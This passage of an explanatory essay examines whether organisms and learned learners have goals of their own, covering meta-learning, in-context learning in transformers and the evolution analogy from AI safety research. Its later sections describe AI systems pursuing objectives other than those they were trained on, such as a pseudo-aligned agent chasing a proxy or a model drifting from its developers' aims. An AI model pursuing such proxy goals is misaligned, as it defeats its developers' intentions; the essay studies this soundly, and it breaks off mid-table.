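Okasha compares an organism's unity of purpose with a person's. A person's goals must be broadly consistent, and their actions must tend to further those goals. If these conditions fail too often, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do. An organism has a similar unity only if its traits serve one overall end, and sometimes they don't. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm carrying a Y. This loss of sperm serves only the chromosome, so it doesn't share an end with the fly's mating behaviour, which serves the fly.

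An organism can meet the biological condition without learning. A reflex animal meets it if all its reflexes help it survive and reproduce. Learning can also make an organism less unified. The dopamine-trained animal might come to work for cocaine, and the prefrontal learner might pursue something that its dopamine system no longer rewards.

However, Okasha proposes this condition for describing evolved organisms *as if* they were agents. A honeybee that eats eggs laid by other workers can look like an agent, but Okasha says it does not really want anything. For literal wanting, Okasha considers two criteria from Anthony Dickinson, who helped develop the devaluation test. The animal's action must depend on whether it currently wants the outcome, and on whether the action still produces it. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without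 being able to learn new facts about cause and effect.

None of these authors discussed these three animals, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts.

| What agency requires | Reflex animal | Dopamine-trained animal | What the prefrontal algorithm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned because of what inner states indicate | Not an agent | Agent | Flexibility |
| Learning from later consequences | Not an agent | Minimal agent | Action for reasons, if it plans |
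| Models of what actions would lead to | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agency, if it builds such models |
| Regulation that keeps the organism going | Agent, if its needs affect the reflex | Agent | Flexibility |
| Flexible pursuit of goals | Agent to a small degree | More of an agent | More agency |
| Levels of internal control | Agent to a small degree at most | More of an agent | More agency |
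| Comparing a goal with the world | Not an agent | Borderline | Planned action, if it plans |
| Traits that serve one end | Agent-like | Agent-like, unless reward misleads it | Flexibility, with some risk to unity |

On Walsh's account and on Babcock and McShea's, faster learning is enough to make an animal more of an agent. On the other accounts, the prefrontal algorithm adds agency only if it lets the animal represent what its actions would lead to.

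### Are the goals on loan?

Even if the prefrontal learner represents pellets and plans how to get them, its goals may seem borrowed from its genes. Dennett explores this idea with a story about someone who wants to see the 25th century and can hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and nobody alive today will live long enough to provide them. One solution is to build a fixed installation for it in a good place, which is roughly how plants live. The other is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger, as an animal does.

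The owner will be asleep, so the robot must make its own plans, learn from its mistakes and decide when to cooperate with robots protecting other sleepers. It will develop goals of its own, some of which may take a century to achieve. Some may harm the owner, for example if another robot persuades it to give up its mission for a different one.

Dennett thinks that a purpose can be real even if it comes from something else. Many people would say that the robot only seems to have goals, because its purpose came from its owner. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would apply to us, since Dawkins's view of organisms as vehicles for their genes puts us in the robot's position. He thinks that our purposes are real, although they derive from natural selection.

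Fodor and the philosopher John Searle resisted this conclusion, holding that a machine's states have only the meanings people give them, whereas human thoughts have meanings of their own. Dennett answers with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was a coin of the same size, weight and metal. The state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the meanings of our thoughts depend on their surroundings and use in the same way.

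Dretske took a position in between. He wrote to Dennett that a machine could not have meanings of its own when it was created but could acquire them later. If so, the robot might begin with its owner's goals and develop its own during its first years of learning.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complains that philosophers dismissed his argument as too radical even though the biology behind it is uncontroversial. He is right about the biology, but it shows only that selection favoured bodies that spread their genes. It doesn't show whether those bodies' goals belong to someone else.

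Unlike the sleeper, who had a purpose before the robot existed, genes never had one. Dennett himself says that genes "cannot reason or represent or figure out anything", and that natural selection doesn't represent anything either. If having a goal means representing an outcome, then genes have no goals, and the animal cannot have got its goals from them.

The other reason is that the robot could represent its owner's survival as its ultimate goal and abandon any plan that threatened it. A rat doesn't represent the survival of its genes and isn't trying to spread them, so learning that saccharin did nothing for them would give it no reason to stop drinking. In this respect, a rat's goals are less borrowed than the robot's.

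The objection can also concern who controls the goals now. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be genuinely responsible for what it does. One reason to doubt this is that such an agent did not choose what it finds rewarding. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post, compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires plus "a little demon" that manipulates them. In a rat, the dopamine system would be part of that demon.

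This would threaten the rat's ownership of its goals if an outsider were doing it, but the dopamine system is part of the rat and responds to what happens to the animal. People can also learn how this system shapes their desires, as when a former smoker avoids a first cigarette because it would bring back the craving. A rat has much less of this control. It may still have goals of its own, but people can own theirs more fully because they can sometimes decide which desires to encourage.

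### Could the answer be neither?

Dennett calls predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent "the intentional stance". Because he sees no sharp line between having goals and seeming to have them, he can deny that the question has a deep answer. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal from its eye might mean "fly", in which case it was wrong, or "small dark moving thing", in which case it was right. If both readings fit everything we could find out about the frog, Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them correct. There may likewise be no exact fact about whether a rat wants sweetness, sugar or energy. And if we can also treat the learning rule or the genes as agents, whether we attribute the goals to them or to the rat may be only a matter of convenience.

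But some descriptions predict better than others. Someone who thinks a rat wants food pellets can predict that it will press the lever less once it is full. Someone who treats the dopamine rule as an agent seeking reward would predict that the rat will keep pressing until the reward is smaller than expected. Devaluation tests on rats with limited training support the first prediction, and the lesion results suggest that the better description also corresponds to something in the brain. Dennett could accept all this because he thinks the intentional stance picks out real patterns, so his view still gives us a reason to attribute the goal to the rat.

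Okasha describes the more radical position of the ethologist David McFarland, who argued that even people do not really act for goals and that natural selection has programmed us to believe we do. Psychologists have found that people tend to see purposes where there are none. This tendency could explain why we talk about what plants want, but it can't explain why a rat presses a lever less for food it no longer wants.

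Another argument for "neither" is that an organism contains too many agents for any one of them to own its goals. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most organisms to regulate themselves at several scales, including metabolism, the immune system and the nervous system. A dopamine neuron may also be an agent, since it is a living cell that controls what crosses its membrane. But their definition of agency applies to one exchange with the environment at a time. The neuron may be the agent that takes in its own nutrients, but the search for food depends on the rat's hunger, memory, senses and muscles working together. The rat is therefore the best candidate for the agent looking for food.

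The last argument is that only persons have goals. Okasha describes a traditional distinction between what persons do and what parts of their brains do. The cerebral cortex processes visual information, but the person sees a car coming and gets out of the way. On this view, neither a brain nor a learning rule pursues anything, so it is a mistake to ask what a learning brain pursues. This is a fair criticism of the question, but it applies only to the parts of an organism. Ruling out whole animals such as rats would take a further argument, such as the philosopher Donald Davidson's claim that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires.

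Okasha replies that if inner representations cause much of what people do, they probably also cause some of what other animals do, because we share ancestors with them and our brains work in similar ways. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its young, and adjusts the display to the predator's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau, who studied this behaviour, argued that it is best explained by the plover wanting to lead the predator away. The plover can't put this into words, but neither can a one-year-old who crawls around a chair to reach a toy, and few people would doubt that the child wants the toy.

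## Do artificial systems learn their own learning rules?

In an animal, it is hard to tell which layer of learning does what, because experimenters can't rerun evolution or freeze every synapse. They can do both with artificial networks, and machine learning has rough counterparts of several of the brain's layers. These systems differ in how much of the learning rule the slow process learns. It may learn a single setting (such as the learning rate), a network's starting weights or, in the most ambitious case that Binz and colleagues describe, an entire learning algorithm.

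### Learning from a prompt

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. After training, it can also learn a new task from its prompt. If the prompt lists some film reviews and labels the positive ones "dax" and the negative ones "wug", a capable model will usually label the next review correctly, although its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It resembles the fast learning in Wang and colleagues' frozen networks, but it was surprising because language models train on ordinary text rather than on sets of related problems.

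Most language models are transformers, networks built around a calculation called attention. For each word, an attention layer scores how well the earlier words match it, then collects information from them in proportion to their scores. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that this calculation can amount to gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, which changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

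Suppose a prompt gives two examples of the rule $y = 2x$, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for $y$ when $x$ is 3. An ordinary learner could start with a weight $w$ of 0 and take one step of gradient descent:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

With $N = 2$ examples and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the learner predicts 3. An attention layer can instead multiply the new input by each example's input, and use the results to weight the examples' answers:

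$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{\text{new}}\, x_i)\,y_i$$

This gives 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3, the same prediction, but no weight has changed. A second layer can take a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and further layers can bring it closer to the correct answer, 6.

Attention matches gradient descent exactly only in a simplified form. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this simplified attention on problems that each had a new random rule and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those in training. Its weights also matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing them. Training also set the learning rate for that step. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform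 the data between steps.

### Do large language models use gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn from prompts in a similar way, but expected their finding to explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the evidence from small networks does not carry over to language models. Researchers had trained those networks only on the kind of problem they then tested. In a model the size of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the hand-built solution would also need some sets of weights to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's weights have far fewer zeros than that. When Shen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA the same examples either in a prompt or as training data for gradient descent, the two methods changed its predictions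 in different ways.

The argument about zeros is weaker than it looks, because many other sets of weights would perform the same calculation. Shen and colleagues also pointed out that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on all the examples at once. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that order does matter if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. But it reports no sign that real models train a smaller network inside themselves, although theorists had shown that this is possible.

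*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two processes can look alike. In a transformer, a prompt has the same effect as a change in the weights of the next layer. Suppose one of those weights is 3 and the prompt raises its input from 2 to 2.5. The output rises from 6 to 7.5, as it would if the input stayed at 2 and the weight rose to 3.75. The actual weight stays at 3, and the equivalence holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network. The paper adds that any series of such changes can be written as gradient descent, so finding an equivalent gradient step is weak evidence that a model is learning by gradient descent. In the paper's experiments, the implied changes did follow ordinary training closely, but only on simple linear problems.

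One rival explanation of in-context learning is that it relies on induction heads, parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), disabling the most important of these heads makes in-context learning significantly worse. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models relied mainly on other heads, which carry a compact representation of the task called a function vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can extract this vector and insert it while the model processes a different prompt, and the model then performs the task there.

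Small transformers can therefore learn to do gradient descent, but large language models probably rely at least partly on other methods. A model that recognises a familiar task from a few examples is more like the expert mice that only had to infer which odour was currently good, though both still count as learned learners.

### Rewards in the prompt

A prompt can also contain rewards instead of correct answers. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a problem, then repeatedly prompted them with their earlier answers and the numerical score for each. The answers improved over successive rounds in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. In the puzzles and the writing, the model scored its own answers. But the prompts also called the scores rewards and instructed the model to try something new or build on its best answers,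 so its pursuit of high scores came partly from the instructions.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, tested whether the scores themselves affect a model's answers. They showed each model eight of its own answers to a question, with their scores, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Higher-scoring answers gained more probability, especially in larger models. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the answers, this relationship disappeared, so the models were using the scores and not just recognising good answers.

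Kaneko and Baldwin also proved that attention can carry out something like a standard reinforcement-learning procedure, which makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar proof for the temporal-difference rule, with each layer performing one round of updates. Like the hand-built gradient descent, these proofs show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but they don't show that language models have learned to do it.

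Language models may also contain something like a reward signal. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified "value neurons", whose activity helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons", which track how that likelihood changes as it reasons. In tests on four layers of one model, switching off 1% of the neurons in a single layer, chosen for their link to value, cut accuracy on maths problems from 75% to an average of 20%. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

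Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply be among the most active. The comparison with dopamine is also incomplete, because dopamine helps to change synapses, while the signal in a model with frozen weights can at most affect what the model does next.

### Evolving plasticity

In-context learning has no counterpart to synaptic plasticity. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2023) combined plasticity with evolution and neural activity in one simulation. Each network had 70 neurons and a lifetime of 400 trials. On each trial it received two binary signals in succession and had to answer 0 or 1. Its task stayed the same for life, such as "answer 1 only if both signals are 1", and it had to work out the task from feedback on its errors.

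There are 16 possible tasks of this kind. Miconi withheld the hardest, "are the two signals the same?", along with its mirror image, and evolved the networks on the other 14. The strength $w$ of each connection had an inherited part and a learned part:

$$w = w_{\text{innate}} + \pi p, \qquad p \leftarrow p + \eta R H$$

The learned part $p$ starts at 0, and $\pi$ scales its contribution. $R$ is the reward, and $H$ is a fading record of how random fluctuations in the receiving neuron coincided with input from this connection. Evolution set $w_{\text{innate}}$ and $\pi$ for every connection, while Miconi chose the formula. Chalmers had instead evolved the formula and started with random weights.

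Each generation consisted of 500 mutated copies of one network, and an algorithm shifted that network towards the mutations that worked best. After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the withheld task within a lifetime, whereas unevolved networks barely improved.

Miconi also tested the system with parts removed. Without plasticity, the networks failed even on the tasks they had evolved with, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. Without evolution, a network with plastic connections performed at chance on the withheld task, even after a single life of 1,000 successive tasks. So this system needed evolution, plasticity and activity, although a much larger network might not need all three. Miconi concedes that the tasks are so simple that within each trial the networks learn to memorise more than they learn to learn.

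Plasticity can also be fast. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, trained a network to change its connections at every time step, depending on the latest reward and the connections' current strengths. It learned a version of Harlow's task in which it needed only one guess, and its only lasting memory was in its connections. Fast changes in synapses could therefore do what Wang and colleagues attribute to activity. The experiments on mice also left this possibility open.

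### Discovering a reinforcement-learning rule

Researchers have also searched for learning rules to use in practice. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value and temporal-difference learning. In 2025 a larger project at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had found a rule that matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several sets of video games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarise the method in *disco rl*.

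Normally, an engineer writes the formula for correcting an agent's policy and its predictions of reward. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, replaced the formula. The agents also made extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so that the meta-network could determine their use. At first the meta-network and its learning rule were random. Many agents then learned using this rule at once, each in its own environment, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance. Some of the extra predictions came to anticipate large rewards.

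A rule discovered on a standard set of 57 Atari games also trained agents well in unfamiliar games with very different displays and controls. Adding more varied games to the search improved the rule, much as Chalmers's formulas generalised better after evolving on more tasks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared different kinds of search, so it is less clear which works best.

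The games supplied the reward, so the search found only a learning rule. Singh and colleagues had instead searched for reward functions.

### Changing weights during use

Some recent language models do change a few of their weights while they are in use. In test-time training, a small set of "fast weights" $W$ changes as the model reads, while the slow weights stay fixed. For each piece of text, the model produces a key $k$ and a value $v$ (here meaning content to store, not expected reward), and adjusts the fast weights so that the key retrieves the content. *Select-TTT* (2026) gives the update:

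$$W_i \leftarrow W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W L\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(k_i),\, v_i\big)$$

$L$ measures the difference between the stored content and what the key retrieves. The update is an actual step of gradient descent, not just something that resembles one. Other models in this family use the delta rule, which also evolved in Chalmers's simulation. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains that the slow weights learn how to construct the updates and use the results.

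The fast weights learn from errors in prediction or recall rather than from rewards. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, they learn by predicting the next piece of text. According to *Select-TTT*, many versions need special layers and a lot of computation to train from scratch, and updating after every piece of text is slow on chips designed to do many calculations at once.

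Fast weights usually store information about one text only. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that continued learning differs from spending more computation on a single question because its effects persist. Many AI agents make learning persist by keeping notes and reusable skills outside the network. Lasting changes to the weights are riskier because new learning can overwrite old. The paper describes a test in which training language models on one new task after another weakened their general abilities, instruction-following and safety training.

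### Comparison with the brain

The brain appears twice in this table, first with evolution as the slow process and then with learning within a lifetime.

| System | What the slow process changes | What the fast process changes | Does fast learning persist? | Does the fast learner have its own reward signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, over generations | Genes that affect wiring, plasticity and reward | Synapses | Often for days or years | Yes, an evolved one |
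| Brain, within a lifetime | Synapses | Activity, and perhaps some synapses | Only for minutes in one study of mice | Not shown; reward information may come from elsewhere in the brain |
| Language model with a prompt | All the weights, during training | Activity | Only while the text is in the prompt | Usually not, but it can score its own answers |
| Miconi's evolved network | Starting weights and the plasticity of each connection | Connections between trials, activity within them | For one simulated lifetime | No, the simulation supplies it |
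| Rule discovered by Oh and colleagues | The meta-network | An agent's weights | Yes, in the trained agent | No, the game supplies it |
| Test-time training | Slow weights | Fast weights | Usually for one text | No, it learns from errors in prediction or recall |

In-context learning is the closest match to the prefrontal proposal, since in both, fast learning happens in the activity of a network trained by slower learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that in-context learning "suffers from long-term memory loss", much like the mice with short-lived memories for odours. But the mouse's synapses keep changing throughout its life, so some of today's experience can affect how it learns tomorrow, whereas a language model's weights normally change only when its developers retrain it.

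The difference in reward matters more to the question of whose goals a learner pursues. A rat in an unfamiliar maze still finds sugar rewarding, because it carries its reward function with it. But the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered will train one agent to push boxes around a warehouse and another to explore a dungeon, depending on what each game rewards. This supports the earlier conclusion that a learning rule has no goals of its own, since the same rule can train agents to pursue different goals.

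## Does the brain's history tell us whose goals an AI system will have?

The same learning rule can train agents to pursue different goals, so we can't predict a trained agent's goals from the rule alone. The agent might pursue whatever its training rewarded, or something that was merely correlated with the reward. AI safety researchers often approach this question by looking at human evolution, because natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who mostly care about other things. How much this tells us about AI depends on which part of the brain's history most resembles neural network training.

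### The evolution analogy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the analogy its best-known form. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A person who designs a bottle cap searches for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

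Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce an error. If the network it produces also searches, for example among plans, then there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is supposed to be the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the standard by which training selects networks, and the mesa-objective is the standard by which the network selects what to do:

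$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy. The network selects the policy that is best by its own objective, while training selects the weights whose policy is best by the base objective. Training therefore evaluates the network's behaviour but does not directly evaluate its objective.

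Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that aims for doors will earn the same reward as one that aims for red things. They will behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. An agent that then goes to the red object was pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective, reaching the door, only in training. Preventing such a mismatch is the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

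In the analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, genetic fitness is its objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants only follow responses that evolution has selected, but people also plan how to get things like food and company, rather than how to spread their genes. Someone who decides not to have children may achieve their own objective while failing at evolution's. The analogy is meant to show that selecting for one thing can produce a capable system that aims at another, and that the difference may become obvious only when circumstances change.

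Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a popular version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking: "You don't get what you train for." In his example, a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it led people with better technology to invent Oreos and Doritos. He expects AI systems that are helpful today to diverge in a similar way.

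Hubinger and colleagues made a weaker claim, calling the comparison "an evocative analogy" that they did not expect to survive close scrutiny. Their definition of a mesa-optimizer also excludes many networks that have learned to learn. A network that learns from its prompt qualifies only if it searches for outputs that serve an objective. The network that planned its way through a maze may qualify, but one that only updates an estimate does not.

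### Why selection might produce planners with other goals

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training will produce an optimizer. Suppose training has a total effort $P$ to spend, and making a network that can do $x$ units of search for itself costs $f(x)$. Whatever is left goes into ready-made responses, but training has to divide it among $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different response. The network can devote all its own search to the situation it is in, so each situation benefits from

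$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With the invented values $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of search grows with the variety of situations:

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Effort per situation | Effort per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A planner is worth building when the world varies. Variation is also why evolution could not replace learning with a fixed behaviour in the cheetahs that had to run in either direction.

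The planner's goals differ from the base objective partly because simple goals require less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing 20 years later. Real children can skip this calculation because evolution has in effect done it for them by making them dislike pain, just as it made the simulated agents find thirst unpleasant.

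### Is evolution more like training or engineering?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution is the wrong part of the brain's history to compare with the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. He compares the genome to the code engineers write, learning within a lifetime to running that code to train a network, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. Engineers take the place of evolution, and they understand much of what they design.

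Byrnes supports this with the history of technology. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed flying machines over many generations. He wrote that people had likewise invented all the familiar learning algorithms, and that automated searches had only adjusted their settings. This argument is weaker now that an automated search by Oh and colleagues has found a rule that matches or beats the best human designs on several sets of games.

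His argument about time has held up better. A brain takes years to build an understanding of the world. If an artificial learner took even a few months, a search that had to train it fully before each small change to its learning algorithm would be too slow to be practical. Engineers would instead look at the results and improve the algorithm themselves.

Byrnes considered five ways AGI might learn about the world. He thought the evolution analogy would work best if training produced a network that already knew a lot and could keep extending its knowledge without further training, but he doubted that this would happen. If training rewards a network for answering questions about a textbook, the network can succeed by already knowing what the book says, so training does less to encourage learning from reading. Engineers would also have to achieve open-ended learning twice, once in the training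 procedure and again inside the network. Byrnes said this was probably the weakest part of his case. Language models already resemble the kind of system he doubted, since they have extensive knowledge in their weights and learn more from their prompts.

### Genes cannot correct thoughts

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares what evolution and training can change. Evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. If an animal then learns something that harms its fitness, evolution does not correct what that animal has learned. Gradient descent, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the network that does the thinking.

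The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve in many fields and the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. People who expect one often point out that humans went from stone tools to Moon landings with little genetic change. Pope explains this by the different speeds of evolution and learning. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, this comes to

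$$2 \times 31.5 \text{ million seconds per year} \times 20 \text{ years} \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

Evolution takes one step per generation. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, so learning updates don't accumulate across generations. Human culture lets some of that learning pass on. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns reaches the next, that is equivalent to about 126,000 updates, so Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

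Pope argues that a developer would have to do three things to get a similar jump for the same reason: build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Developers have little reason to do this. One meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

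The figure of a billion is only illustrative. It is unclear what counts as one update in a brain, and a changed synapse in one person is hard to compare with a changed gene frequency in a population. But even if the figure is 1,000 times too high, a brain still makes more than a million updates for each step of evolution.

Pope also disputes what our taste for modern food shows. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. In Pope's terms, this is a new brain training in a new environment, rather than an already trained brain entering one. A developer would not be surprised if two networks trained on different data behaved differently.

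### How much can a genome specify?

Evolution is also limited by how much information a genome can hold. Byrnes puts the human genome at less than a gigabyte, and the number of synapses in the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) at more than 100 trillion. Even at one bit per synapse, describing them all would take 12,500 gigabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. Byrnes later added that counting synapses is a poor way to measure what a brain knows, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks that people learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes.

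Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an "information funnel" and point out that ordinary deep learning has no such funnel, because training sets every weight directly. This difference weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training. A small genome favours compact general methods, such as learning and planning, over long lists of responses. A large network has room for such lists, so training puts less pressure on it to become a planner.

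A small genome also favours simple goals. A liking for sweetness needs little more than a connection to the tongue, but evolution could not have given early humans a desire to spread their genes, because that would have required an inborn concept of DNA, which they had no way of discovering. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so training could give it a goal that refers to human wishes, though this doesn't mean that it will.

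These objections are strong enough that we can't infer that an AI system's goals will be as far from its training objective as ours are from fitness. They don't show that its goals will match that objective, because learning within a lifetime can also miss its target.

### Goals that the designer did not expect

Byrnes makes this point himself in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at spreading their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video-game worlds indoors. Some take medicine to suppress the hunger she gave them, and others take hormones to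 avoid pregnancy. Ev is surprised by what they do even though she designed all their drives, and engineers who write a reward function might be surprised in the same way.

People do not always pursue reward, either. Byrnes says he does not want to take cocaine, although it would strongly activate his brain's reward system. He has come to want other things, and the prospect of more reward does not automatically override them.

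The human case therefore has two gaps, one between fitness and the innate drives, and another between those drives and what a particular person wants. The evolution analogy treats both together as a failure of inner alignment. On Byrnes's mapping, the first gap is a failure of outer alignment, because the designer chose drives that did not fully capture her aim. Only the second is a failure of inner alignment, and it isn't always bad, since it lets someone refuse cocaine.

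Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system beforehand and watch it at work. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference. He has less faith in testing, because a system that keeps finding new ideas and options will keep meeting situations the tests did not cover.

### Does reasoning bring back the inner loop?

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman prefers to compare training to evolution, and in-context learning to an animal's learning. He points out that evolution approaches gradient descent under a few assumptions, because the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* on the book's website, also describe evolution and gradient descent as blindly adjusting inner parameters to get some outward behaviour, though they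 acknowledge that the two processes differ.

This mapping has become more plausible as language models have learned to reason at length. A model may write thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, while its weights stay fixed. If developers then train it on whether the answer was right, each update in the slow process of training contains a long, faster process of reasoning, much as each step of evolution contains a lifetime.

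The resemblance is still limited. A newborn has none of its parents' learned knowledge, whereas a model starts each problem with everything earlier training stored in its weights. Training can also make each written step more or less likely, while evolution has no record of what an animal thought. The ratio is also much smaller, since even 100,000 written steps per weight change would be about 12,600 times fewer than the brain updates in Pope's estimate.

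The inner process also matters more if it can go beyond what the model learned in training. In January 2025 Byrnes doubted that publicly available models could keep building on their own ideas as scientists do, because they lost what they had worked out once it was no longer in the prompt, unless developers trained them further. But he did not rule out that models would overcome this limit within a year. A model that overcame it could discover options that its training never covered, as people did when they invented contraceptives, and developers could not assume that it would still want what they had trained it to want.

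### Did evolution succeed with humans?

Everyone in this debate agrees that few people consciously try to maximise their genetic fitness, but they disagree about whether this counts as a failure. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from 2023, presents both views.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a great success by evolution's standard, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. In his view, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. We have found no ruins left by such a species, but this is fairly weak evidence because few species have come close to human intelligence. Cannell also acknowledges that we would not be here to ask the question if our ancestors had failed in this way.

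His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. One commenter describes a gene that spreads because it helps its carriers a little, even though it makes the whole species reproduce less, as tallness did in the forest where average fitness fell. By the standard of relative success, people do badly, since they often pass up chances to spread their genes. Byrnes notes that if people wanted to maximise their fitness, they would be "bidding their life savings" to become sperm donors.

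Both views assume that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that this is technically incorrect. Selection produced particular drives, such as hunger and a liking for sweetness, which still guide much of what we do. Sotala therefore thinks evolution suggests that alignment can survive a change of circumstances quite well.

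Sotala's point fits the earlier conclusion that natural selection has no goals. If it has none, human behaviour can't go against them, and whether humans are a success depends on which measure we choose. Byrnes likewise says we can't know whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and we can give her any aim we like.

AI developers do have aims, so for them alignment can succeed or fail. But Cannell's standard would be too low for most of them, because he counts a species as a success even if most of its members fail. A developer whose model takes part in millions of conversations has reason to worry about a serious failure in any one of them.

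### Where would agency lie?

The two mappings direct attention to different parts of an AI system:

| | Evolution as training | Lifetime learning as training |
|---|---|---|
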